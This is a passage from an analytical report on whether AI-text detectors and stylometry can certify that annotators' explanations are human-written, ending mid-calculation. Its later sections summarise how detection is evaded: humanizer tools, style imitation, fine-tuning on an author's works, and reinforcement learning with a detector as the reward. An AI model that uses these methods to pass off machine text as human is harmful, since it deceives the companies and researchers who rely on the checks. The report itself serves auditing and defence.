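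The last column matters most for certification, because a certifier can accept more false positives than an accuser can. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 83.7% of Mechanical Turk participants seemed to use AI. If a detector flagged 5% of human texts and missed 0.1% of AI texts there, a text that passed would still have a 99.5% chance of being human. However, one in 20 human texts would fail. The calculation also assumes that people paste AI text unchanged, and it is somewhat optimistic because Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the errors.

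Detectors are less accurate on short texts. On passages under 50 words, Pangram's false-positive rate reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews, and it missed 22% of the news passages by Claude Opus 4 (probably two out of nine). GPTZero missed 44% of the same news passages, and OriginalityAI rejected some short texts. Pangram now requires at least 50 words. Masrour explains in *Why does Pangram have a minimum word count?* that the software needs enough context for a reliable prediction. NVIDIA asks its annotators for explanations of 10 to 50 words, so almost all of the explanations would be too short to check individually. A company could combine one annotator's explanations and test them as a single text, but I know of no published error rate for that, and the result would be hard to interpret if only some of the explanations were pasted from an AI.

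In July 2026 the company released Pangram 4. The company's own figures, in *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026), are a false-positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one human text in 24,000, and a miss rate of 0.34%. Citing the company's documentation, Kharisma (2026) notes in *Pangram 4 review* that both figures are for English and that the miss rate is 1.24% across 18 languages, 3.2% for Persian and 5.3% for Urdu. False positives stay very rare in every language, so the higher miss rates affect certifiers more than people who fear a wrongful accusation. Pangram also warns that the detector makes more errors on source code, short factual answers, templated writing, technical manuals and mathematics, and annotators write a good deal of such material.

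Outside tests support Pangram's stated false-positive rate better than its stated miss rate. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages archived before 2022, and it flagged two. This is consistent with the company's rate, which predicts about one. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), the slightly newer Pangram 4.1 flagged no fully human documents but missed 3.3% of fully AI ones, about ten times the company's rate. Visokay and colleagues also found that Pangram 4 missed 29% of the AI texts in a non-English set, although those texts came from models of around 2023.

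Differences in miss rate matter a great deal where AI use is common. If 83.7% of submissions are AI-written and false positives are negligible, a text that passes a detector with a miss rate of 0.34% has a 98% chance of being human. That chance falls to 86% with a miss rate of 3.3%, and to 40% with a miss rate of 29%. A labelling company would do better to measure the miss rate on its own tasks, by having current chatbots complete them, than to rely on a general figure.

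Some people can also detect AI text well. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to judge whether a person or an AI had written each of 300 articles. The majority verdict of five people who often wrote with ChatGPT was wrong about only one article, fewer than most of the software tested. People who rarely used chatbots did little better than guessing. The frequent users noticed typical AI vocabulary, but also judged formality, originality and clarity. Jabarian and Imas point out that such readers can't screen text on a large scale. These readers could still review the few texts that software flags, and unlike the software, they can give reasons.

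### What an "AI percentage" measures

Many texts mix human and AI writing. In *EditLens*, Thai and colleagues (2025) built a detector for such texts. They had language models edit human texts and measured how much each edited version differed from its original. They then trained a classifier to predict that difference from the edited version alone. Its score estimates how much an AI changed the wording, from 0 for human text to 1 for fully AI-generated text.

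A detector's score contains little information about who had the ideas. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, the detector Pangram 4.1 correctly classified the prose as human in 96% of documents where a person had written up an AI's ideas. An annotator who restates a chatbot's reasoning in her own words would therefore usually pass a detector's check.

Detectors can rate a text as AI-written even when an honest writer drafted it and used AI only for polishing. *Nature* tested an article by Elena Vicario, director of research integrity at the publisher Frontiers. Vicario reported coming up with the ideas and writing the first draft without AI, using AI only to polish the text, and then having people edit it again. According to Science and Technology Daily, an older version of Pangram rated the article 100% AI, and Pangram 4 rated it 96%.

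Pangram divides a document into segments, judges whether each one looks human, AI-generated or mixed, and calculates the percentage from those judgements, so neither number is the share of words that an AI wrote. If polishing gives every paragraph the style of a chatbot, the percentage can approach 100 even though every idea came from the author. The company reports that Pangram 4 labels only about 0.01% of AI-polished student writing as fully AI. That test used tools such as Grammarly, which may change a draft less than a chatbot asked to improve it.

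A second score, which Pangram supplies to other software, is easy to misread in a different way. Kharisma gives its formula as the probability that the text is AI-generated plus half the probability that it is AI-assisted. A text therefore scores 0.5 if it is certainly AI-assisted, but also if it is equally likely to be entirely human or entirely AI-generated. A labelling company might reasonably accept the first text and investigate the second, but it couldn't tell them apart from the score alone.

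Intermediate verdicts are also less reliable. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays written before ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled those essays "AI". When the researchers also counted "mixed" as AI use, Pangram's false-positive rate was much higher, and GPTZero's rose about tenfold once they also accepted low-confidence verdicts. A study that ran 81 essays through Turnitin, described in Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026), suggests that such detectors may overstate light AI use and understate heavy use.

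### Finding text that is certainly human

To measure false positives, researchers need texts that people certainly wrote, so most use text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They can't assume that recent writing is human, and using a detector to select it would remove the false positives they want to count.

Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI?* (2026) used an open detector from the EditLens project to score a sample of 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Pew found signs of substantial AI writing or editing on one in ten pages from July 2026. But the detector flagged about 1% of pages collected before ChatGPT existed. Pew treats those flags as mostly errors, partly because Pangram's commercial detector flagged far fewer of the same pages.

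Old text makes it possible to correct an estimate for a whole collection. If a detector flags a share F of all texts, the share that an AI wrote is roughly

b = (F − f) / (1 − f − m)

If F is 10%, f is 1% and the miss rate is, say, 25%, then b is about 12%. The correction works for a large collection but can't identify which pages were wrongly flagged. Where AI text is rare, false flags may be a large share of all flags. Pew Research Center found that 0.2% to 0.4% of pages on government sites were flagged before ChatGPT and about 0.8% in early 2026, so perhaps a third to a half of the recent flags are false.

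False-positive rates measured on one kind of text may not apply to another. Visokay and colleagues set the same open detector to flag 1% of human texts in standard test sets. It flagged 8% of real web pages from before 2022, apparently because website templates triggered it. They also estimate that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, more than twice Pew's figure from the same archive a month earlier. Unlike Pew, they corrected for AI text that the detectors missed and excluded pages with very little text. Estimates of b can depend heavily on such choices.

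Old text has two further drawbacks. First, it may have been in a detector's training data, which makes the test too easy. Visokay and colleagues found a similar problem with AI text. The share that the open detector caught fell from 90% to about 73% when they excluded test sets related to its training data. Second, people may write differently now, for instance because they have picked up phrases from chatbots, so a false-positive rate measured on essays from 2019 could be too low for someone writing in 2026. Researchers can avoid both problems by recruiting people and watching them write, but this is expensive and the resulting collections are small. One collection that Visokay and colleagues used has only 95 texts written without AI.

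The shortage of suitable human text also limits what anyone can conclude about non-native writers. Liang and colleagues (2023) found that detectors flagged more than half of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Those detectors relied heavily on how predictable the text was, and the result no longer describes the best tools. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangram's detector flagged none of the same essays. That is weak evidence by itself, because the essays have been public for years and the company ran the test, but independent results agree with it. Kharisma cites a Brussels study in which Pangram flagged none of 40 papers by people writing in English as a second language. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) relays a test in which it flagged none of 150 articles published in the *Pan African Review* before 2024.

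These samples are too small to rule out a false-positive rate of one or two percent, but they do rule out rates close to those of 2023. For annotators who work in a second language, the larger risk now comes from translation and polishing. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 flagged 0.17% of human academic texts after Google Translate translated them, compared with 0.02% of academic texts in English. An annotator who writes her reasons in Urdu and asks Claude to translate them would submit a text with Claude's watermark throughout, even though the judgement and ideas were all her own.

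## Identifying a writer by style

Detectors compare a text with AI writing in general. A labelling company that keeps its annotators' earlier work could instead use stylometry, the identification of writers from measurable habits of style, to compare each new text with what the same annotator wrote before. Chatbots are mostly bad at copying an ordinary person's style from a few samples. But stylometry works best on long texts of the same kind, and annotators write short ones. The company can also rarely be sure that the earlier work is the annotator's own.

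### Choosing the right question

In attribution, an analyst has a text and a list of candidates, and asks which of them wrote it. In verification, the analyst has writing samples from one person and asks whether that person wrote the text. Detectors are instead used to assess whether any human wrote it.

Suppose a company receives an explanation under the name of an annotator who has worked there for a year. Attribution would compare it with the writing of every annotator at the company and name the closest match, even if a chatbot wrote it. An AI-text detector would pass it even if another person wrote it. Only verification tests whether this annotator wrote the text, which is the claim the company wants to certify. *When Writing Style Drifts* (Kiefer, Balthes et al., 2026) points out that a verification system can also judge writers it has not seen before without retraining, so it can be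 used for new staff.

### From word counts to style embeddings

Older methods count very common words such as "the", "of" and "but". Everyone uses these function words constantly, hardly anyone notices how often, and they depend less on the topic than nouns do. Burrows's Delta is the best-known way to compare them, and Evert, Jannidis and colleagues (2016), in *Outliers or Key Profiles?*, call it one of the most successful algorithms in the field. It first converts each word's frequency into a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations above or below the average writer:

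z = (frequency in this text − average frequency) / standard deviation

Delta is then the average gap between the z-scores of two texts, over n words:

Δ(T, A) = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ(T) − zᵢ(A)|

Take three words, two candidates called Ana and Ben, and an unsigned text. The frequencies, which are invented, are per 1,000 words:

| | "the" | "of" | "but" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average writer | 60 | 30 | 5 |
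| Standard deviation | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Ana | 70 | 35 | 3 |
| Ben | 55 | 30 | 8 |
| Unsigned text | 65 | 35 | 4 |

Ana's z-scores are 1, 1 and −1, Ben's are −0.5, 0 and 1.5, and the text's are 0.5, 1 and −0.5. The gaps between the text and Ana are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, so her Delta is 0.33. The gaps for Ben are 1, 1 and 2, so his Delta is 1.33. The method therefore attributes the text to Ana. The rarest word, "but", contributes most to the difference between the two Deltas. Without the z-scores, "the" would outweigh it because "the" is more common.

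Delta would pick Ana even if neither of them wrote the text. To use it for verification, an analyst has to add a cutoff and accept Ana only if her Delta falls below it. The cutoff involves the same trade-off as a detector's threshold.

Other methods count sequences of characters, which also capture punctuation, word endings and habitual phrases. One slides a nine-character window along two texts and measures how many of the resulting fragments they share.

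The newer approach is to train a neural network to turn each text into a style embedding, a long list of numbers. Training pushes the lists for texts by the same person closer together and those for texts by different people further apart, so the network works out for itself which habits matter. Software then compares two lists, u and v, by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

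An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers. The cosine similarity of two lists equals 1 when they point in the same direction, and subtracting it from 1 gives a distance. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six embedding models on Amazon reviews of about 700 words by 2,144 people. With the best model, LUAR, two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. The researchers attributed two reviews to the same person if the distance was below 0.265. The two groups overlap, and their reported spread implies that roughly one verdict in ten is wrong.

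A language model can also compare two texts without any training on authorship. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities the model assigns to words to measure how well one text's style carries over to the other.

### What accuracy depends on

Attribution gets harder as the list of candidates grows, though more slowly than one might expect. In *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) tried to match anonymous writing to one of 100,000 bloggers. Their software's first guess was right in just over 20% of cases, compared with one in 100,000 by chance, and the right blogger was among its first 20 guesses in about 35%. When the software was allowed to give no answer, over 80% of its guesses were right, but it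 identified only about 10% of the bloggers. The previous limit was about 300 authors, according to Narayanan's post about the work, *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012).

Language models now link pseudonymous accounts better than older methods do, according to *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). But the paper's system summarises and searches what people post, so it can link accounts with little help from style, using facts about their lives that a chatbot could also repeat.

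The length and type of text matter at least as much as the number of candidates. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested 50 systems on texts in ten languages. For texts of up to ten tokens, the best system put another text by the same author among its top five guesses 19% of the time. For texts of more than 500 tokens, the best rate was 54%. By type of text, the best rate was 84% for research papers, where the subject probably helps identify the author, and 12% for shopping reviews.

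Verification looks much better on the same benchmark. The best system had an equal error rate of 7.6%, which means that, with the cutoff set to make both errors equally common, it rejected 7.6% of same-author pairs and accepted 7.6% of different-author pairs. This figure overstates how well the system recognizes style, because Huang and colleagues drew the different-author pairs from all ten languages at once. Judging by each language's share of the collection, about 87% of these pairs are in two different languages, and a system could reject those without considering style. In the worst case, all the wrongly accepted pairs would come from the other 13%, and the system would be accepting more than half of the different-author pairs written in the same language. The equal error rate is therefore a poor guide to how well the system can tell apart two annotators who both write in English.

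Kiefer and colleagues set a harder test with over 150,000 pairs of texts from a single German fan-fiction site. They report F1, a score out of 1 that combines the share of claimed matches that are real with the share of real matches that the system finds. The best systems scored 0.89 on reviews, 0.80 on stories and 0.78 on forum posts. A system trained on stories or forum posts lost about 0.2 when judging reviews.

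The software also scored lower when the reviews were written further apart in time. It scored 0.90 on reviews written less than a year apart, but 0.69 on those written nine to ten years apart. That is barely better than the 0.67 a system would score by labeling every pair "same author" if half the pairs were real matches.

PAN, a long-running series of competitions in text forensics, used to be the standard test of verification. Its 2022 contest mixed essays, emails, text messages and business memos, and entrants found it extremely difficult to identify writing habits that persisted across them. A human-or-AI task replaced the verification contests in 2024 (*Overview of PAN 2026*, 2026), so PAN has no verification results for current systems. For the new task, *Overview of the ‘Voight-Kampff’ Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff et al., 2025) reports that the best of 21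 detectors scored an F1 of only 0.65 when sorting texts by how people and AI had combined to write them.

### Disguise and imitation

These tests assume that writers aren't trying to fool anyone. Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt dropped that assumption in *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012) and asked people to hide their own style or imitate someone else's. An earlier paper by Brennan and Greenstadt, *Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques*, had found that hiding reduced the accuracy of attribution to that of random guessing, and that imitation succeeded 68% to 91% of the time, depending on the method. The participants had no training and spent only 30 to 40 minutes on the task. *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2026) obtained similar results but argues that the 2012 study overstates the effect of disguise because it had no control group,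 and people's style varies somewhat from one text to the next even when they aren't hiding it.

Imitating someone else's style is a bigger problem for a certifier than hiding one's own, since an annotator who hides her style only gets herself rejected. But imitation can fail on small details. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) recounts the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife, Debbie, and sent emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he did too, but he used them in a different grammatical role, and forensic linguists spotted the difference.

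Chatbots make it much easier to imitate a writer's style, but whether they do it well depends partly on how researchers measure success. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) studied 400 everyday writers. They gave language models five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, then asked the models to recreate that text in the person's style. Verification software compared each imitation with the original. It accepted 95% to 97% of the imitated news articles and about 96% of the emails as the same person's work, but only 50% to 66% of the Reddit posts and 17% to 21% of the blog posts.

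The high acceptance rates are weak evidence that the models imitated a person's style. When the models got the summary but no samples, the software still accepted at least 93% of the news articles and about 85% of the emails. Those models had no examples of the person's style, so the software must have been responding largely to content, or to the general manner of news and business email. The samples made more difference on blogs, where they roughly doubled a very low success rate.

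Zeng and Nini controlled for content by having GPT-4o, a model from 2024, rewrite someone else's text in each target's style. Six verification methods mostly rejected the imitations, and elaborate prompts worked no better than a one-sentence request. Some methods rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected real writing by other people. On emails, LUAR's rate of correct rejections was 69% higher, in relative terms, for the imitations than for other people's writing. This is probably because people repeat themselves, while GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than the targets did. The methods may therefore have been detecting AI text as well as checking for a particular author.

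Newer models did only a little better in Gupta and Ishihara's experiment. They chose the 100 Amazon reviewers with the most consistent styles, gave each of six models three reviews by one person, and asked for a review of a different kind of product. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never got below the cutoff of 0.265. Grok 4.1 Fast got below it in 1.5% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5%.

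Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5% of attempts, largely by copying. Its reviews contained around 700 exact sentence matches with the samples under each of two prompts, one of which forbade copying. When the researchers compared two sets of reviews by the same people, they found 58 such matches. A company could catch this copying by searching for repeated sentences. Reviewers with the most uniform style were easier to imitate, but an unusual style made no consistent difference.

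A more determined imitator may still succeed. Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues in which more strategic attacks, using open models, passed as the target in up to 78% of cases. An imitator can also fine-tune a model, training it further on the target's own writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the two approaches on famous novelists and other prize-winning authors. Graduates of creative-writing programmes and AI models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in an author's style, and readers chose between them without knowing which were written by AI.

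When the models had only instructions and examples, expert readers favoured the human imitations by about six to one for faithfulness to the author's style. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the same experts chose the AI passage about 74% of the time, and general readers chose it about 80% of the time. Pangram's detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) also finds that expert readers' preference for human writing reverses after fine-tuning.

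The AI passages in that contest were compared only with other imitations. Readers didn't judge whether a passage could pass for the author's own work, and Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't report a test with verification software. Fine-tuned models may therefore be less convincing to a verifier than they were to readers, but the poor results from prompting are no reason to assume that they would be.

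### Checking an annotator against her own record

Stylometry has as much trouble with bare scores and one-line reasons as detectors do. Kiefer and colleagues excluded every text shorter than 50 words, which would rule out nearly all the explanations NVIDIA collects. Pooling an annotator's explanations would give a longer sample, but if she had pasted only a few of them, the combined text might still match her profile. Shared guidelines also push annotators towards the same phrases. Demonstrations are longer and suit the method better, although instructions often prescribe their style too.

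The profile may be wrong. If an annotator has used a chatbot since her first week, her profile describes the chatbot's style, so the next text she pastes will match it and the first one she writes herself may not. Kiefer and colleagues found no consistent drop in accuracy on texts written after ChatGPT's release, but they had no record of which writers used AI, and many fan-fiction writers dislike it and may have avoided it. The company could collect a supervised writing sample when it hires her, but that sample will be a different kind of text from her later explanations and will grow out of date.

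The annotator is also unusually well placed to defeat the check, because she has everything she has ever written and can correct whatever sounds wrong. Most research on imitation concerns a stranger with a few samples of someone's writing. She may not have enough text to fine-tune a model well, since the novelists' models learned from whole books. But restating the chatbot's answer in her own words would get her past verification, just as it gets her past a detector. A match is evidence that the styles are similar, but it can't show how the text was produced, so some companies prefer to record the typing itself.

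Verification would also produce many false alarms if a company routinely used it to screen annotators. Even at the optimistic error rate of 7.6%, checking 1,000 honest annotators once each would reject 76.

Comparing styles is more promising as a way to notice a sudden change. Suppose an annotator has written 3,000 explanations in a year. Most start with "I prefer B because", misspell "definitely" and stop after one sentence. One Monday the openings begin to vary, the spelling becomes perfect, and every explanation weighs a strength against a weakness. The company can compare hundreds of her explanations from before that date with hundreds from after it. The task is the same and the time gap is short, which largely removes two of the main causes of error. This is also an easier problem than the one in PAN's *Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis 2026* (2026), where software has to find the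 exact sentences at which a document's author changes.

A sudden change in an annotator's writing style could mean she has started using a chatbot, or has lent her account to someone else, which a detector would miss. It could also mean she has installed a grammar checker or moved to a different project. The company can narrow this down by checking her colleagues' writing. If everyone's style changed that week, new guidelines are a likely cause. If only hers did, a supervisor could ask her to do a few tasks on a video call before drawing any conclusion. An annotator who had always used a chatbot would show no such change, at least until the chatbot's developer released a new version.

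## What happens when AI text is disguised

Commercial detectors miss little AI text when nobody has tried to disguise it. When someone asks a chatbot to imitate a particular writer, or runs its answer through a humanizer, detectors miss anywhere from about one percent of the text to nearly all of it. False positives on ordinary human prose mostly stay rare, so disguise is mainly a problem for people certifying that text is human-written.

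### Imitating a particular writer

In July 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a test of three detectors on the work of well-known writers and on AI imitations of it. It collected 495 passages from before 2022, each about 500 words long, with five from each of 99 bloggers, short-story writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read samples of every author's work and wrote a new piece in the same style. Each model then wrote a second piece on the same topic from a short, ordinary request.

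| | Human passages flagged (of 495) | Plain AI text missed (of 297) | Imitations missed (of 297) | Scientific imitations missed (of 99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 | 0 | 30 (10%) | 25 (25%) |
| GPTZero | 0 | 2 (1%) | 32 (11%) | 24 (24%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 (4%) | 1 (0.3%) | 53 (18%) | 29 (29%) |

The type of writing mattered more than the choice of detector. All three missed 24% to 29% of the scientific imitations but only 1% to 5% of the fiction. Scientific prose is impersonal and full of set phrases, so few signs of AI authorship may remain once a model's usual style is gone. Pangram did worst on Gemini's scientific passages, missing 16 of 33. With so few passages, the true miss rate could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

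Pangram and GPTZero sometimes classified an imitation as a mixture of human and AI writing, and Epoch AI counted those verdicts as misses. A certifier would presumably reject a "mixed" text. If mixed verdicts count as detections, Pangram missed 6.1% of the imitations and GPTZero 8.8%. This stricter rule added no false positives here, because neither detector classified any human passage as mixed, but it did add some on the application essays described earlier.

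A detector with a true false positive rate of 0.6% would still have about a one in 20 chance of producing no false positives in 495 passages, so this result doesn't show that the rate is zero. The passages also come in groups of five by the same author. In the extreme case, if a detector always gave an author's five passages the same verdict, the test would amount to 99 independent trials, and the corresponding rate would be 3%. The evidence for much lower rates comes from larger collections, such as the old web pages that Visokay and colleagues tested.

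An imitation can look human even if it doesn't look much like its target's writing, and most of the imitations in Gupta and Ishihara's experiment didn't. A company that compares submissions with genuine samples of an annotator's writing might therefore catch some imitations that a detector misses, but Epoch AI didn't run both checks on the same texts.

Mantzarlis's test, in which Pangram passed most of his rhyming and repetitive AI texts as human, is closer to a worst case than a typical one because he built the set around a weakness he had already found. He writes in Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector* that he came away "relatively impressed" by Pangram.

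### Humanizers

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame tested a more direct form of disguise. They took 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013–15 and 336 from 2023–25. They used Gemini 3 Flash to make three AI versions of each: a rewrite of the abstract, a rewrite that also drew on the full article, and a new abstract written from the article alone. They scored everything with Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero, ran it all through Undetectable AI, a commercial humanizer, and scored it again. The ranges below cover the two periods.

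| | Pangram 3.2 | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Originals from 2013–15 flagged | 0% | 0% |
| Originals from 2023–25 flagged | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Light AI rewrites flagged | 64–80% | 38–49% |
| AI versions missed before humanizing | 14–19% | 38–44% |
| AI versions missed after humanizing | 97–99% | 96% |

One pass through the humanizer made both detectors nearly useless. The humanized texts were longer than before, but they used fewer long words and a less varied vocabulary.

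In the light rewrites, Gemini saw only the abstract. Karr and colleagues treat these as a stand-in for permitted help with language, and conclude that honest AI editing is more likely to be punished than evasion. The comparison makes the detectors look a little worse than it should, because the researchers asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond fixing grammar. But labelling companies still face this problem. An annotator who reaches her own judgement and has a chatbot rewrite her reasons may well fail the check while a colleague who copies everything from a chatbot and humanizes it passes.

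The flags on recent originals are harder to interpret, since nobody knows which of those abstracts had help from AI. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts and 2% of those in chemistry. Real AI use is probably the main explanation, because neither detector flagged a single abstract from 2013–15, in theology or any other field. The researchers also found that scores rise with long words and academic vocabulary, which might suggest a bias against the humanities.

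Pangram has announced progress against humanizers several times. Masrour (2025), in *Pangram can now detect AI humanizers*, reported that a new model caught over 90% of high-quality humanized text. Thai (2026), in *Introducing Pangram 3.2*, announced a version that was four times better at this on an internal test set. That version missed over 96% in the Notre Dame test. The company says Pangram 4 catches the AI component 98.83% of the time across 13 common humanizers, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. Epoch AI and Notre Dame both tested earlier versions, so their results don't contradict this figure, but version 3.2's result at Notre Dame is a good reason to want outside tests of Pangram 4.

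Pangram (2025) explained that it misses some humanized text because it won't accept more false positives. That choice suits accusers better than certifiers.

### Outside results for Pangram 4

The best outside evidence on Pangram 4 comes from *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on existing collections of disguised AI text. The researchers aren't fully independent, because one of them co-wrote Pangram's technical report and the company gave them research credits. Across seven collections, Pangram 4 caught 99.7% of the AI texts before disguise and 94.7% after. It did worst on a set of 200 humanized peer reviews, catching 78.5%.

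Of 7,706 texts that Jabarian and Imas had put through the humanizer StealthGPT, Pangram 4 detected 99.9% of those with at least 500 words but 85% of the shorter ones. Most of what annotators write is under 500 words. On the same collection, the detection rate of an open detector from the EditLens project fell from 95% to 5%, so an estimate of AI use based on such a detector would miss almost everyone who used this humanizer.

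Rajendhran and colleagues also ran Pangram 4 on 289 of Notre Dame's older abstracts. It caught 96.4% of the AI versions before humanizing, but flagged only 9% of the humanized texts. Judging by its size, the humanized set includes the human originals, which the Notre Dame team had also put through the humanizer. Even if every flagged text was an AI version, Pangram 4 caught at most about 12% of the humanized AI versions.

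That is far from 98.83%, and the choice of humanizer doesn't fully explain the gap. In October 2026 a public leaderboard tested 11 humanizers on essays, blog posts, business emails and similar texts, using seven commercial detectors. Undetectable AI, which had defeated detectors on scientific abstracts, did worst on this everyday prose, with the detectors giving its output an average 13% probability of being human. The leaderboard may have used a different version or different settings, but the result fits Epoch AI's finding that scientific writing is the hardest to check. A labelling company that buys technical explanations should therefore put little trust in a figure averaged over many kinds of text.

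Pangram 4 also flags honestly edited writing. It flagged 55% of the student essays in one collection after a language model made minor corrections, and 94% after a rewrite that kept the content. Rajendhran and colleagues counted a wholly "AI-assisted" text as flagged, so these results don't contradict Pangram's claim that it rarely labels polished student writing as fully AI. A company that accepts AI-assisted explanations would need to use the detector's separate labels for AI-assisted and fully AI text, but it would then accept any humanized text that the detector labels as AI-assisted.

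### Damage to the facts

Humanizers can change what a text says. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) checked the leaderboard's 363 rewrites for numbers, dates, names and words in quotation marks. Twenty of the 33 source texts contained such details, and each of the 11 tools changed or dropped at least one detail in 35% to 65% of those 20.

Many of these changes were harmless, since most of the altered quotations were sample phrasings or rhetorical questions, which can be reworded without making anything false. When the researchers counted only numbers and names, the share of texts with at least one altered ranged from 11% to 58% depending on the tool, and it was a fifth or more for ten of the 11 tools. The ranking of the tools is unreliable because each rate rests on about 20 texts and AI systems rather than people validated the checking program. The general finding is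 more reliable, since the previous month's texts gave similar results.

Tools that evaded detectors better were not clearly worse at keeping facts (correlation −0.46, confidence interval −0.65 to 0.08). The two tools that detectors caught most easily still altered details in about half the texts. An open humanizer kept facts much better on American government prose, losing under 3% of the numbers and about 1% of the names.

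A humanized demonstration may be worse training material for a developer than the chatbot's original answer, because disguising the text can introduce factual errors, such as a wrong date. Such errors are poor evidence of humanizing, though, since tired annotators make them too. A company could learn more by asking the annotator where a figure came from.

### Why disguise works

A chatbot starts as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Its developer then trains it on demonstrations and preference data until it behaves like an assistant. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors detect machine generation itself or the effects of this later training. They took the first sentences of 256 human passages and 256 AI passages, had models continue them, and gave GPTZero and Pangram only the continuations.

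When a human wrote the opening sentence, GPTZero gave text from the base version of Llama 3 8B an average 96.7% probability of being human, and Pangram gave it 98.8%. For the instruction-tuned version, the figures were 30.3% and 17.1%. The Qwen3 models showed a similar gap. The two versions of Llama have the same architecture and pretraining data, so the detectors were apparently detecting traces of assistant training.

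This makes sense because nearly all the models that write Pangram's AI training examples on request have had assistant training. The finding also fits Pangram's failure to flag most passages from the models that Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned on novelists' books. Fine-tuning on ordinary prose probably removes much of the assistant's manner.

More support comes from a detection method called IRM, which the audit by Wang and colleagues describes. It compares the probabilities that a tuned model and its own base model give to the same text:

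score = ln p_tuned(text) − ln p_base(text)

The score is 2.3 if assistant training made the text ten times as probable, and negative if it made the text less probable. On a standard benchmark, this score separates human from AI text better than Binoculars does, even though it measures only the effect of that training. It does worst on human text that a language model has polished, which also has the assistant's style.

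Annotators couldn't easily cheat with a base model, because base models continue text and don't reliably answer questions. Llama 3 8B is also a small model from 2024 whose explanations would be poor. The result matters more for interpreting a "human" verdict, which means that the detector found no sign of an assistant's style, usually, but not always, because a person wrote the text.

Researchers can also train a model directly to avoid detection, using reinforcement learning with a detector in place of the reward model. Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026), in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, used this method to raise a small model's success at evading one detector from 1.5% to 98.5%. Its output became shorter, simpler and less varied. Their entries came only sixth and seventh in a competition against detectors that the model hadn't trained on, so much of what it had learned was specific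 to the training detector.

A model can lower a detector's score by writing something simpler or different, so evasion rates mean little unless the rewrite keeps the original meaning. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, required rewrites to meet a minimum similarity to the original. Their model evaded an open research detector 72.5% of the time, compared with 3% for plain paraphrasing. Without the requirement, the rate was 89.5%. The model could query this detector throughout training, and a commercial detector that changes without notice is harder to evade.

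### Looking at ideas instead of wording

Disguise mostly changes a text's wording, so a detector might do better by ignoring the wording. Rajendhran and colleagues built IdeaLens, which uses a language model to reduce a document to an outline of its points. A classifier then judges from the outline whether a person or an AI had the ideas. When the ideas are an AI's, the outline tends to contain details that would fit any similar subject and to leave out costs and unsolved problems.

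The researchers tested IdeaLens on a case that defeats both ordinary detectors and stylometry, where someone takes a chatbot's ideas and writes them up herself. Seventeen computer scientists wrote 50 stories from outlines of AI stories, without seeing the originals. Pangram 4 flagged 8% of them and IdeaLens flagged 68%. IdeaLens also caught 86% of the humanized peer reviews, slightly more than Pangram 4.

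It isn't yet a good check on annotators. It caught only 58% of the texts that Jabarian and Imas had humanized, apparently because the humanizer had changed the content as well as the style. It caught 97% of stories by older models but only 51% to 79% of those by four newer ones. The researchers trained it on documents of at least 500 words, and a two-sentence explanation has almost no outline. Even in principle, it would struggle with factual questions, because the right answer is the same whoever thinks of it.

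### What a pass is worth

The certifier's formula turns these miss rates into the probability that a passed text is human. Suppose that people wrote 60% of the submitted texts and the detector never flags a human text. If it misses 10% of AI texts, the result is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 94%

If it misses 96.6%, as Pangram 3.2 did on Notre Dame's recent abstracts, the result is

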